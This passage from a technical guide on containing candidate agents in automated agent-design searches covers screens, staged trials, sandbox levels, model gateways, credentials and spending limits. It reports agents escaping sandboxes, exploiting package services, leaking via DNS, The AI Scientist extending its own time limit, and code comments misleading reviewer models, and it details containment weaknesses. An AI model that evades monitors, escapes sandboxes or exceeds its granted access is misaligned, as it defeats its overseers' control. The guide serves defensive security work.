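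The opposite default, refusing whatever the check doesn't recognise, closes many of these gaps but also rejects more legitimate designs. For example, a rule against executing generated text as code would have rejected every candidate in the ARC experiment, where the agents had to answer by writing programs. Static checks are therefore best at enforcing narrow rules that no legitimate candidate needs to break, such as a ban on importing the scorer.

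The agent's commands don't appear in the scaffold, but a system can check each one when the agent issues it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that runs read-only commands immediately, blocks commands known to be destructive, and saves a copy of the files before running any others. If one of those other commands fails, the system restores the copy.

In Yan's tests, the system blocked all 20 attempts at destructive commands and undid all 20 failures. But 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The system also restores files only when a command reports an error. If a command that isn't on the forbidden list successfully deletes the wrong directory, the system treats it as a success and discards the saved copy. Yan acknowledges that the system also can't take back a request already sent to another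 machine. The paper gives the added time as 14.5%, but its measurements of 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 with it make the increase about 39%.

### Reviewers and predictors

A language model can compare what a change is supposed to do with what the code does, so it can catch problems that pattern matching can't, such as a function called "clean_up" that deletes the evaluation logs. This review takes only a model call or two per candidate. *OpenAI4S* includes it as an option for code that the static check can't classify.

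If the reviewing model is unavailable or the call fails, the code runs anyway, though it doesn't run if the model returns an answer that the software can't interpret. A separate screen for biological and chemical risks can return "allow", "escalate" or "block", but "escalate" doesn't make the software wait for a person to decide. These defaults are understandable in a tool for scientists who don't want an outage to stop their work, but in an unattended search they mean that a network fault can switch off the review for hours without anybody noticing. The search should stop when the reviewing model stops working, which leaves it idle for a time but doesn't lose any designs.

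A candidate's code and comments can also mislead a reviewing model. They go into the reviewer's prompt, so a comment claiming that the sandbox makes a dangerous call harmless may influence the verdict. If the same model wrote the code, it may repeat its own mistake when reviewing it. Using several reviewers doesn't remove the problem, since at least one review committee has approved an insecure change. The share of harmless designs that a model rejects depends heavily on its instructions, so an operator should measure that share on known examples before using the model to discard candidates.

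Human readers understand the purpose of the project and can ask why a puzzle-solving agent needs the network, but they are slow. At ten minutes per candidate, reading 1,000 candidates takes 167 hours. Reading only the 59 that an earlier screen rejected takes about ten hours and would recover most of the 50 harmless designs, but it would miss the harmful one that passed. Someone who reads a hundred harmless programs for each harmful one will also start to skim. Human review is better reserved for a few points where the stakes change, for example before a candidate gets internet access or when the search first adds a new tool.

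A learned predictor of harm would remove the need to read the candidates. The predictors adapted from neural architecture search estimate only success. Nöther and colleagues mention models that predict both performance and safety as future work, so there is little evidence yet that they would help. Training such a predictor would first require someone to produce examples of harmful runs. It would also be least reliable for designs unlike its training data, so a cautious operator would have to reject many of the most original candidates.

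### Staged trials with growing privileges

Agent design can still borrow SafeOpt's procedure of starting from what is known to be safe and widening the range only after good results. The operator can widen the candidate's privileges instead of allowing designs further from a safe one. The stages in the Darwin Gödel Machine add tasks but not privileges, since its agents have a shell from the start.

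A staged trial could first run each candidate with prepared replies in place of the language model, no network, and only throwaway files. A candidate that runs cleanly would get the real model and a few small tasks. One that also scores well would get the full benchmark, and only finalists would get access to any outside services the tasks require. Every stage needs its own checks for side effects.

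Staged testing catches endless loops, runaway disk use and other errors that appear early, while they can do little damage. It misses rare behaviour. A candidate that does harm in 1% of its runs has a 90% chance of completing 10 runs without harm, and a 55% chance of completing 60. Staged testing also misses behaviour that appears only when the candidate gains a new privilege. An agent that has never had a network connection has had no chance to misuse one, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave with one. The final stage must therefore be contained as strictly as if the candidate had never been tested.

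Staging also rejects some good designs. An agent built around web search will fail a stage that has no web access, and a search that ranks candidates by their scores at that stage will produce fewer such agents. Replacing the web with a small set of saved pages would let some of them pass.

A search can still work with fewer runs in its early stages. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that scaffolds keep improving with sparse feedback, although removing feedback made the search much worse. It recommends separating this sparse testing from a more thorough evaluation of the finalists. This arrangement was meant to save money, but it would also keep most candidates from ever running with full privileges.

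### How repeated search wears down a fixed screen

The 90% figure in the example applies to a single attempt by each candidate, but a search makes many attempts. Meta Agent Search lets the meta agent repair a failing design up to five times, and it would be natural to treat a rejection by the screen as another error to repair. If the harmful part stays in the design and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of six versions (the original and five repairs) passes is 47%. After 22 versions, it is 90%. Many repairs would remove the harm, but the search can't distinguish a repaired design from one that has only become harder to recognise.

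Selection makes this worse because a harmful candidate that passes the screen can enter the archive and become a parent, and its descendants inherit whatever got it through. The screen may catch 90% of harmful candidates in the first generation but almost none of these descendants later. This doesn't require any intention to deceive; Ofria's simulated organisms had none when they evolved to get past his replication test.

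*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints suited to an early stage of an open-ended search may stop working later, so someone has to keep adapting them. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) builds this adaptation into a search for safer scaffolds. It first improves the scaffolds against a fixed benchmark, then evolves new tests that expose remaining weaknesses and uses those tests in the next round. Developers could maintain a screen the same way, by regularly writing harmful candidates that it misses and updating it to catch them.

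Withholding the reasons for a rejection also slows the erosion, because it gives the meta agent less information. But it wastes calls, as Yan saw when small models kept repeating a forbidden command without understanding the refusal. The 50 harmless designs in the example also stay lost, because the meta agent is not told what to change. A reasonable compromise is to explain violations of simple published rules, such as a forbidden import, and to give no explanation when a reviewer judges a design harmful.

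The operator should also have people read a random sample of accepted candidates, because a falling rejection rate can mean either that the designs are getting safer or that they are getting better at passing the screen.

### Searches that score safety

Some searches try to produce safer designs by including safety in the score. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolves multi-agent scaffolds and evaluates them on both capability and safety benchmarks. The paper reports that its "blue" mode, which looks for safe scaffolds, improved performance on the safety benchmarks by an average of 79.4% while at least maintaining capability. In "red" mode, the search also optimised capability but found scaffolds that were vulnerable to attack. A search can therefore find capable designs that are safe or unsafe, and a score based only on capability does not favour the safe ones.

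*MaMa* turns the search into a contest. A meta agent proposes a system of agents, and a second model, the meta-adversary, picks one agent in it and replaces its instructions with malicious ones. The meta-adversary tries 25 such attacks on each design and learns from the most damaging. The meta agent then sees the five strongest attacks and revises the design. The search maximises

q(clean run) + η · s(attacked run),

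where q is the quality of the work, s is safety, and η is the weight given to safety, set to 1 in the experiments. Judge models rate both on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives safety ratings for the initial systems, which already had common safeguards, and for the best designs that the search found. The attacked ratings are averages over the five strongest attacks.

| Environment | Initial system, no attack | Initial system, attacked | *MaMa* design, attacked |
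|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The best designs often required one agent to request a risky action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Most of these designs remained safe when the adversary controlled up to three agents, although the search had prepared them for only one. The safety judge agreed well with human ratings of 50 episodes, which is some evidence that its scores are valid. Quality dropped when the search itself used stronger attacks. With three malicious agents during the search, the personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

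When safety and quality are added into one score with η = 1, a design can offset a one-point loss in safety with a one-point gain in quality. SafeOpt, by contrast, never accepts a value below its threshold, however good the result would be. An operator who uses a safety score should therefore also set a minimum for it. The safety score in *MaMa* also measures only whether a system can withstand a compromised member, not whether an uncompromised candidate will damage the machine it runs on.

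Both searches obtain the safety score by running the candidate, so the score comes too late to protect that run. It can protect later runs if the search refuses to run a low-scoring design again or use it as a parent, but each new candidate is untested when it first runs. Measuring safety can even make the trial runs more dangerous when the search deliberately runs each design with malicious instructions. The attacks that the meta-adversary found included a file with a recipe for the poison ricin, enormous bank transfers, and the program that deleted all the user's files. These attacks took place in benchmark environments, and a search of this kind needs such an environment for every design.

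## Isolating the candidate from the machine

Some harmful candidates will get past any screen, so the sandbox has to limit the damage they can do. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine a candidate shares with the operator's other programs. A sandbox's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its boundary to hold. In AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation*, this base includes hardware and firmware as well as software. A fault in any of these parts can let a candidate escape, so it helps to keep the base small.

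### Six levels of isolation

The weakest arrangement is to run the candidate inside the search program. The two then share memory, open files and keys, and a Python candidate can read or replace the search's variables without exploiting any vulnerability. If the candidate uses up the memory or ends the process, the search stops too.

Some products try to restrict code inside a shared process by blocking certain operations. Langfuse (2026), which makes tools for monitoring language-model applications, warns that a single bug in such a check lets an attacker into the environment that holds Langfuse's credentials, network access and other customers' data. Cloudflare runs customers' code this way on a large scale, but it adds process sandboxes and patches the underlying JavaScript engine within 24 hours, which few research groups could keep up.

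A separate process has its own memory, so the candidate can no longer change the search's variables directly. But by default the process has all the permissions of the account that started it, which is how an agent in AgenticEvolve could search the host's home directory. The operator can remove most of these permissions through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network.

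*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox of this kind for Linux. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders the program may read. A supervisor outside the sandbox decides cases that depend on what the program is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular address. The supervisor refuses any request it can't check reliably. A candidate in this sandbox still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude such flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses.

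A container gives the candidate a separate view of the system. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents' code on clusters of machines, uses containers that each have their own file system, processes and network stack. The container shows only the host files that the operator has made available. But it still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw exposes as much as it would from a restricted process. A container with loose settings, such as one that runs with administrator rights, can be weaker than a tightly restricted process.

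Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes far fewer kinds of request to the host. Attackers who exploit a fault in it control only that program, which the host still restricts, so they normally need another fault to take over the machine. However, some software runs more slowly under gVisor or not at all. Wang and Zheng mention build tools in particular, which coding agents use constantly.

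A small virtual machine, or microVM (such as Amazon's Firecracker), runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware, so a flaw in that kernel exposes only the virtual machine. The candidate and the host still share the processor and the software that simulates the hardware, and a flaw in either can expose the host. MicroVMs leave out most of the devices that ordinary virtual machines simulate, because the code for each device might contain a flaw. Although Wang and Zheng developed a competing tool, they recommend a microVM when hostile programs from several users share a machine.

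A separate computer shares neither a kernel nor a processor with the operator's other work. It usually still shares a network, and often storage and a management system that staff use to restart it or reinstall its software. A fault in any of these can expose other machines. A candidate that takes over the computer keeps control until someone reinstalls the software, so later candidates may run on a compromised machine.

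Graphics processors complicate the choice because a container that uses one needs access to its driver, a large piece of software that runs partly in the host's kernel. According to documentation hosted on Mintlify, Hyperagents gives a container this access only for its robot-simulation tasks. Other searches can likewise limit access to the tasks that need it without losing anything.

### What isolation costs

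Wang and Zheng give start-up times for several kinds of sandbox. The other columns of the table multiply these times by the size of a search. The ARC search with Meta Agent Search made 10,000 runs. Giving each program a fresh sandbox would require 210,000 start-ups if each run executed 21 programs, the most that the best ARC agent runs on one task.

| Level | One start-up | 10,000 start-ups | 210,000 start-ups |
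|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | 6 ms | 1 minute | 21 minutes |
| Container (Docker) | 300 ms | 50 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| Container with its own kernel (gVisor) | 200 ms | 33 minutes | 11.7 hours |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 100 ms | 17 minutes | 5.8 hours |

Wang and Zheng describe a test for only the first two rows. They ran a trivial command on a workstation, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They list times for gVisor and Firecracker without describing a measurement. The gVisor time looks low, since gVisor often runs under Docker and would then also need Docker's start-up time. The table has no row for a separate computer, but reinstalling one after every run would probably take minutes.

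Giving each run its own sandbox is practical at any level short of that. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's roughly 2,850 runs, container start-up adds about 14 minutes to a two-week search. Start-up time matters more when every small program gets its own sandbox. For FunSearch's million or so samples, containers would add 83 hours in total, or 33 minutes when spread over its 150 evaluators. Sandlock can avoid most of this delay by loading the shared software once and then making about 1,900 confined copies per second, or a million in about nine minutes.

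After start-up, Sandlock did not measurably slow Redis, a database program, while Docker slowed it to about 76% of normal speed. A busy database is a poor stand-in for an agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the language model. If an agent waits for 90% of a run and the rest slows to 76% of normal speed, the run takes only about 3% longer.

Speed is therefore rarely a good reason to choose a weaker level of isolation for an agent search. Labour is a better reason, since someone has to build and update container images. MicroVMs also need hardware virtualisation, which many rented machines don't offer.

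### File and resource limits

A strong boundary helps little if the operator leaves valuable files inside it or lets one candidate use the whole machine. The settings in this table matter at every level, including on a separate computer. A mount is a host folder that the operator makes available inside the sandbox.

| Setting | Harm it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No administrator rights | Changes to system files and to the limits themselves | Anything the restricted account may do |
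| Read-only mounts | Deleted reference files, edited scoring code | Reading and copying the same files |
| Disposable workspace | Damage to the operator's own copy of a project | Bad files among the results that the search keeps |
| Time limit | Endless loops and programs that sleep forever | Harm done before time runs out |
| Memory limit | Crashes of the search or of other runs | Many runs that together need too much |
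| Process limit | Processes that multiply, as in The AI Scientist | One process that keeps a processor busy |
| Disk limit | Storage full of checkpoints | Small harmful files |
| Destruction after each run | Files and background programs left for the next candidate | Anything already stored or sent elsewhere |

A limit can fail because it measures the wrong thing. GenProg's sleeping programs used no processor time, so only a limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. The candidate also must not be able to change the limit, since The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit. Memory limits have to account for all the runs on a machine, because 16 simultaneous runs limited to 8 GB each can use 128 GB.

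*Code execution*, the manual for the agent-building library adk-rs, points out that ending the command that launched a container doesn't stop the container. The library therefore names each container and kills it by name when time runs out. It also removes administrator privileges by default and prevents programs in the container from gaining new ones.

Limits that are too tight reject good designs, such as an agent that compiles a large project before testing it, but loose limits catch only the worst failures. According to Mintlify, Hyperagents allows six hours for editing the code and five hours for evaluating it on each group of tasks, so a candidate that hangs in both steps can occupy a container for 11 hours even with one group of tasks. An operator can set a better limit by timing a trusted agent on the same tasks and allowing a few times its longest run.

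Some tools enforce a limit less strictly than its name suggests. Sandlock limits memory by counting what a program requests through certain system calls, which is enough to guard against accidental overuse. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the kernel's own resource controls, which containers normally use, are stronger against a program that deliberately looks for gaps in the accounting.

A search can create the disposable workspace by copying the project before each run or by using a copy-on-write system, which stores only the changes. Sandlock offers copy-on-write. The candidate appears to edit the real files, but its changes go into a separate layer that the operator can inspect, keep or discard. If a command successfully deletes the wrong folder, which Yan's system would miss, the original stays intact unless the operator accepts the deletion.

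Hyperagents starts each generation in a fresh container, copies the outputs to the host and then restores the code with Git, a version-control tool. A Git reset doesn't stop background programs or undo changes elsewhere in the container, but removing the container does both. According to Mintlify, Hyperagents removes the container after every generation, even if an error occurs. But all the tasks in one generation can share a container, so a program left running after one task could still affect the next.

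AI Engineer recommends writing down what may enter and leave the sandbox and what resources it may use, with evidence that each limit is enforced. For a disk limit, for example, the evidence would be a test program that tries to exceed it. Wang and Zheng ran ten such checks on Sandlock, including attempts to read a forbidden file and to start too many processes, and Sandlock passed all ten. Checks like these take minutes and reveal settings that don't work, but they provide little evidence that the sandbox would withstand an attacker who looks for a flaw in it.

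### Starting the sandbox before the candidate's code

A sandbox protects the machine only from code that runs inside it. This is easy to get wrong in Python, because importing a file runs its top-level code. A search might import a new candidate into the main program to check that it has a function called "forward", and use the sandbox only for the task. By then, the candidate could already have deleted files or copied keys.

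Checking the program's text is safer because Python can parse a file without executing it. Parsing shows whether the syntax is valid and which functions the file defines. Any check that runs the code, such as ELITE's imports and short tests, belongs inside the sandbox.

Sandlock creates a new process but doesn't let it load the untrusted program until the supervisor has attached and the kernel rules have taken effect. It also will not start if the kernel lacks the features it needs. A search that silently continued without protection would be worse than one that stopped, because the operator would still believe the protection was there.

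Installing software needs the same care, since many packages run scripts during installation. If a candidate requires an unfamiliar library, installing it can run unknown code before the candidate itself starts. Loading a candidate's results can also run code if they are saved in Python's pickle format, so the search should accept results only in a plain format such as JSON.

### What published systems report, and what their code provides

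Published design searches and a related research system mostly describe their safeguards in a few sentences.

| System | Reported isolation |
|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Containers and manual inspection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sandboxes with time limits and limited network access |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Containers without network access; read-only mounts of the host's file system |
| AutoResearchClaw | Docker containers; no network during experiments; read-only scoring code |
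| Hyperagents | A fresh Docker container for each generation; time limits of five and six hours |

All of these systems isolate candidates in containers, so a flaw in the host's kernel would defeat the isolation in any of them unless the operator installs something like gVisor. Containers were a reasonable choice for weaker models, which were unlikely to find such a flaw. Hyperagents' documentation on Mintlify advises also running the whole system on a dedicated machine or virtual machine. The reason given is that the search pushes models in new directions over many generations, where their alignment is least reliable.

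Liu and colleagues say their safeguards for the Mendel Gödel Machine follow the protocol of earlier self-improving agents, and they call for a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent writable storage outside its container. Read-only mounts keep a bad edit from spreading to the host. The agent can still read any secrets in the mounted folders, so an operator who copies this arrangement should mount only the folders the task needs.

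*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and runs experiments and writes papers about them. It executes generated code much as a design search does, though it isn't one. The container has network access while it installs software and downloads data, then loses it before the experiment starts. Package scripts therefore run inside the container, but while it still has network access. The paper compares six research systems and credits only AutoResearchClaw with sandbox security. The developers were rating their own system, but the result is consistent with The AI Scientist's minimal sandboxing.

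Released research code does not always include the protection described in the paper. The set-up instructions for Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search have the user create a Conda environment, install the required packages and store an OpenAI key in the shell. Conda keeps Python packages separate between projects, but it doesn't restrict which files a program can read or delete. None of these steps creates the containers that the paper mentions, so new users apparently have to supply their own.

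The released instructions for the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to its paper. Zhang and colleagues require a working Docker installation before the search can start, but they don't mention time, memory or network limits in the instructions, so users have to look for them in the source code or add their own. They also tell users to put their model keys in a start-up file on the host and, if Docker reports a permission error, to add their account to the group that controls Docker. On a standard installation, members of that group effectively have administrator rights. Candidate code that ran in the outer search program by mistake, for instance during an early import, could then take over the whole machine.

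### Would proper configuration have been enough?

The incidents of 2026 started a dispute about whether sandboxes can contain capable agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, observes that most of the agents involved in recent incidents used network access that someone had provided on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox. Anthropic's and AISI's evaluations both fit this description.

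OpenAI's case can support the same view, even though its agents did exploit unknown flaws. An attack of that kind depends on a series of steps, and the defender has to block only one. Separate package services would have kept the agents from organising, and stopping the run at the first alert would have ended the attempt weeks before the attack. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the compromised server, it left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Patching that flaw, like the other two measures, required no new research.

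The package service was the only network outlet that OpenAI had permitted, and the agents found a series of previously unknown flaws in it, which no administrator could have patched in advance. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to show that such machines can't contain a capable agent. Closing known holes may also just lead agents to look for others. Green recounts that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

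The last case supports both sides. Security engineers have known for years that DNS can carry hidden messages, so blocking this channel is a matter of configuration. But OpenAI had just spent two months tightening its defences and still missed it. Proper configuration may have prevented the incidents, but if organisations with professional security teams keep making such mistakes, that may be little help to a research group with one part-time administrator.

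The damage that a single mistake could do is also growing. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says it believes that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of a failure, while the possible damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely.

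The evidence supports the first side's account of how most incidents happened and the second side's view of how far configuration can be trusted when a frontier model has a shell. The tester's result applies to an off-the-shelf virtual machine, whose features, such as a display, gave the agent more code to attack. It is weaker evidence against a stripped-down microVM, but it shows that using a virtual machine does not guarantee isolation.

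An operator can prepare for unknown flaws by using two boundaries that are unlikely to fail together. In the earlier example of 20 planned searches, containment must fail at most once in 20,000 attempts. Two boundaries that each fail once in 150 attempts would achieve this if their failures were independent. A process sandbox inside a container doesn't meet that condition, because one kernel flaw can defeat both. A microVM on a dedicated computer comes closer, particularly if the computer holds no keys or private data and a separate device controls its network connection.

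That is a sensible minimum for a search that gives a frontier model a shell. A well-configured container is easier to justify when a weaker model writes short functions that need neither a network nor secrets. A search over a closed set of harmless operations needs little more than limits on time and memory.

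## Network access, model access and credentials

An operator can completely isolate a FunSearch function, but an agent has to call a language model, so its sandbox needs at least one connection to the outside.

Evaluation software often runs the scaffold outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no route to the model. AISI describes its own evaluation software, Inspect, as calling the model from outside and sending in only the commands that the model requests. This works when the operator trusts the scaffold. In a design search, the scaffold is the untrusted code, so it has to run inside the sandbox and needs a route to the model. Searches over a fixed workflow language are an exception, because the operator's own program can read the workflow as data and make the model calls itself.

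### Serving the model inside or outside the boundary

One option is to run a downloaded model in the same sandbox as the candidate, so that the network can stay closed and there is no key to steal. But every sandbox then needs its own copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB of memory, so 16 parallel runs would need more than 2 TB. The sandbox also needs access to GPUs and their drivers, and the candidate might tamper with the model server.

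Most groups would have to share one model server among all candidates. According to NVIDIA, its OpenShell software does this with a router that intercepts each model call and forwards it to a server on the operator's own hardware, while network rules block outside providers. Prompts stay on that hardware, so this arrangement suits tasks that contain private data. However, the shared server is outside the sandbox, so it needs much the same protection as a connection to a commercial provider.

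A model gateway is a service outside the sandbox that passes on a candidate's model calls, holds the keys and enforces limits. It lets the search use commercial models, with whatever filters their providers apply. The provider sees every prompt, including any file contents the candidate includes.

### One call through the gateway

AISI's *Agent Bridge*, the documentation for connecting outside agents to Inspect, describes how a sandboxed candidate can call a model, for example to explain a failing test. The candidate sends a request without an API key to an address inside its own sandbox, and a small relay there passes the request to Inspect on the host.

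The gateway identifies the run and checks which model the candidate requested. Inspect's bridge serves only models the operator has chosen. If a request names any other model, the bridge sends it to the default model and logs a warning. The operator should read those warnings, because a design that relies on two models might otherwise get a score based on only one.

Next, the gateway checks the size of the request and the remaining budget. Suppose the request contains 20,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 4,000, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The call can cost at most $0.10 + $0.10 = $0.20. The gateway should reserve this amount before forwarding the request. If it only compared past spending with the limit, a candidate with $0.20 left could send 50 such requests at once, pass the check each time and spend $10. Once the reply arrives, the gateway releases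 the unused part of the reservation.

The gateway then adds the key and forwards the request. By default, Inspect's bridge drops almost all the headers the candidate sent, because a header can change a request's billing, limits or behaviour. The operator's settings also determine the provider's service tier and whether the provider stores the conversation.

The gateway logs the exchange and returns only text. This matters because some providers offer web search, page retrieval and code execution on their own servers. A candidate with no network connection could request one of these tools in a model call and reach the internet through the provider. Inspect's bridge withholds these tools unless the operator grants them. It also rejects images and documents given as web addresses, because something outside the sandbox would have to fetch them, and the address could carry stolen data. AISI notes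 that most ready-made coding agents for Inspect grant web search by default, so an operator who wants a closed network has to switch it off.

The returned text can still include a harmful command, which only the sandbox can contain. By default, any process in the sandbox can call the bridge, including programs the candidate wrote. Limits therefore have to apply to all processes in the sandbox combined. The log reliably records the model's replies, but the prompts it records include the candidate's own account of what its tools did, which may be false.

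### Denying all other traffic

Under default-deny networking, the operator lists the permitted connections and the network drops everything else. For many searches, the list needs only the gateway's address and port. The host should enforce the list, because a candidate can ignore a proxy setting inside its sandbox. Containers can often reach services on their host through an internal address, so traffic to the host needs a separate rule. A firewall that covers only IPv4 may also leave IPv6 traffic unfiltered.

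NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends restricting DNS to trusted servers so that candidates cannot use it to leak data. But a trusted server may still forward a query for an unfamiliar name, and that name can contain the data being leaked. The operator can turn DNS off for a candidate that calls only a gateway at a fixed IP address, because the candidate doesn't need to look up any names.

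Rules based on addresses can also be too coarse. Wang and Zheng point out that one permitted address may lead both to the intended service and to endpoints that an attacker controls. Sandlock can therefore check the method, host and path of a web request as well. For encrypted connections, this works only if programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. A gateway doesn't need this certificate because it receives the candidate's request directly and makes the encrypted connection itself.

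Every service a candidate is permitted to use is part of the containment boundary, as OpenAI's package service showed. The candidate can attack the service, and if the service has wider access than the candidate, a flaw in it can give the candidate that access. Even a service without flaws can extend the candidate's access. OpenAI4S normally blocks direct connections from generated code, but the code can retrieve information through the host. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list that can restrict which domains the host contacts is off by default.

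GitHub counts the firewall and the model proxy among the trusted parts of its system for running agents. An operator should patch such services promptly, remove functions that candidates don't need and give the services as little access as possible. Before each search, a test program in the sandbox should try to reach an outside website, a DNS server, the host and another sandbox, and every attempt should fail.

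### Installing packages before the network closes

Candidates often need software libraries, but a permanent connection to a package service is a risk. By default, AutoResearchClaw installs dependencies and fetches data in separate phases, then closes the network for the experiment. Liu and colleagues close it to stop the code from sending results out or downloading ready-made results. The container image already includes more than 80 scientific packages, and common datasets are available as read-only folders, so many experiments have little to download.

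The firewall rules that close the network are inside the container. The experiment runs as an ordinary user, but AISI warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights in its container, and it might then be able to remove the rules. Closing the connection from the host is safer. The earlier phases are also risky because an installation script can send out anything it can read, so the container should hold no private data or keys during them.

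Alternatively, Wang and Zheng suggest that the supervisor withdraw network access when it detects that setup has ended and the untrusted program is starting. They caution that recognising a command by its name is not a security boundary, since hostile code can rename a tool. The signal to withdraw access should therefore come from the operator's own software.

A design search can separate the phases further by installing packages on a build machine that has no keys or private data. The machine installs a fixed list of package versions and saves the result as an image, and every trial run starts from that image. If a candidate needs a new library, the search can queue it for the next build. AutoResearchClaw can close the network completely because its experiments don't need an outside model, but an agent does need one, so its last phase has to leave the gateway open.

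Phased installation can make good designs fail. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, 11 of the 13 invalid runs failed when the system refused to draft a paper without usable results. Recurring causes included datasets that the sandbox couldn't load and missing packages. A design search should record such failures separately, or it will reject designs because the sandbox image was incomplete.

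### Credentials that candidates never hold

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey, reports that many agent frameworks still guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables. Programs in the same sandbox can often read these variables. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) explain in *CapSeal* that an agent holding a key can reveal it as well as use it. In their design, the agent gets permission for narrowly defined actions, and a trusted broker performs them.

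*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare agents in which a proxy holds all the keys. The proxy runs in a separate container next to each agent's container, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the keys. The proxy also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests, which restricts what the attacker can do with it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of a similar arrangement. A program without a key sent a request to GitHub, a vault outside the sandbox added the credential, and GitHub accepted the request. The researchers then looked for secrets in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the program's own copy of the request, and found none. All 16 checks had the expected outcome. This is good evidence that the arrangement avoids the usual mistakes,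 but little evidence that it would withstand a candidate that attacks the vault itself.

Some tasks need their own credentials, for example to read a private code repository. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker issue short-lived ones for the task. If a run lasts at most an hour, its token can expire after an hour, so a copy left in a log soon becomes useless. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse during that hour, so the token should also allow only what the task requires.

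The gateway still has to hold a real key for the model provider. That key should belong to an account that the group uses only for this search, with a small amount of prepaid credit. Anyone who breaks into the gateway could then spend only that credit, and couldn't use the key to access the group's other projects.

### Spending limits

Suppose a search produces 80 candidates and gives each one up to 60 trial runs averaging $6 each, roughly the cost of a coding task in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The operator sets limits of $15 per run, $500 per candidate and $25,000 for the whole search. The table shows the most the trial runs could cost under different combinations of these limits.

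| Limits in force | One run | One candidate | Whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run only | $15 | $900 | $72,000 |
| Per run and per candidate | $15 | $500 | $40,000 |
| All three | $15 | $500 | $25,000 |
| Whole search only | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

A limit on the whole search caps the operator's total spending, but without other limits, a single faulty run can use up the budget and end the search. A limit on each run prevents this, but thousands of runs just below that limit can still add up to a large bill. The limit per candidate catches a design that is expensive on every task. A candidate that completes all 60 tasks at the average price costs $360, so the $500 limit per candidate leaves some room. At the same average price, the Darwin Gödel Machine's roughly 2,850 runs would cost about $17,000, well below the limit on the whole search.

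The example leaves out the cost of writing the candidates, which needs its own limit. A spending limit is still necessary when the number of agents is capped. OpenAI4S allows a session to create up to 1,000 child agents, which could cost $6,000 at $6 each. Child agents' model calls should count towards the budget of the run that created the agents.

The gateway has to enforce all three limits, since STOP and ShinkaEvolve showed that limits are weak when candidate code can bypass them. In the commercial system that Lens documents, a proxy calculates the cost of each call and attributes it to the sandbox that made it. Once the sandbox reaches its spending limit, the proxy returns an error, but the sandbox keeps its files and continues to run. This suits a design search because a candidate that reaches its limit can still submit unfinished work. The search should record that the limit ended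 the run, so the operator can tell an expensive design from a bad one.

### Keeping parallel runs apart

Candidates that run at the same time should have no way to exchange messages or files. Each sandbox needs its own disposable workspace and its own network, with a route to the gateway but none to other sandboxes. Shared datasets and package caches should be read-only. A cache that saves whatever a candidate downloads is writable in practice, even if the candidate has no upload command.

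Candidates can also pass data to each other through the model provider. If they all use the same account and the gateway forwards every kind of request, one candidate could store a file or conversation with the provider and another could retrieve it. Inspect's bridge refuses requests that refer to a stored earlier response, so the agent has to send the whole conversation each time. A gateway for a design search should likewise forward only requests for new text.

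Even isolated candidates share the gateway's capacity. A candidate that sends thousands of requests can slow down the others until they time out and get worse scores, so each run needs its own rate limit. In principle, two candidates could also signal to each other by varying their load on the gateway. GitHub leaves such hidden channels out of its threat model. Most searches can reasonably do the same, because these channels are much slower and harder to use than a shared writable folder.

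### Tasks that need the outside world

Some agents have to browse the web, send email or buy things. A spending limit at the gateway does little to prevent harm from these agents, because writing a harmful email costs less than a cent. The operator has to decide how much of what they interact with should be real and how much should be simulated.

| Method | Realism | Risk to people who never agreed to take part |
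|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | Good for reading, poor for actions | None from the run itself, but recordings may contain personal data |
| Simulated service | Depends on how well the simulation copies the real service | None while the network stays closed |
| Approved live target | Highest | Real, because actions can reach people beyond the target |

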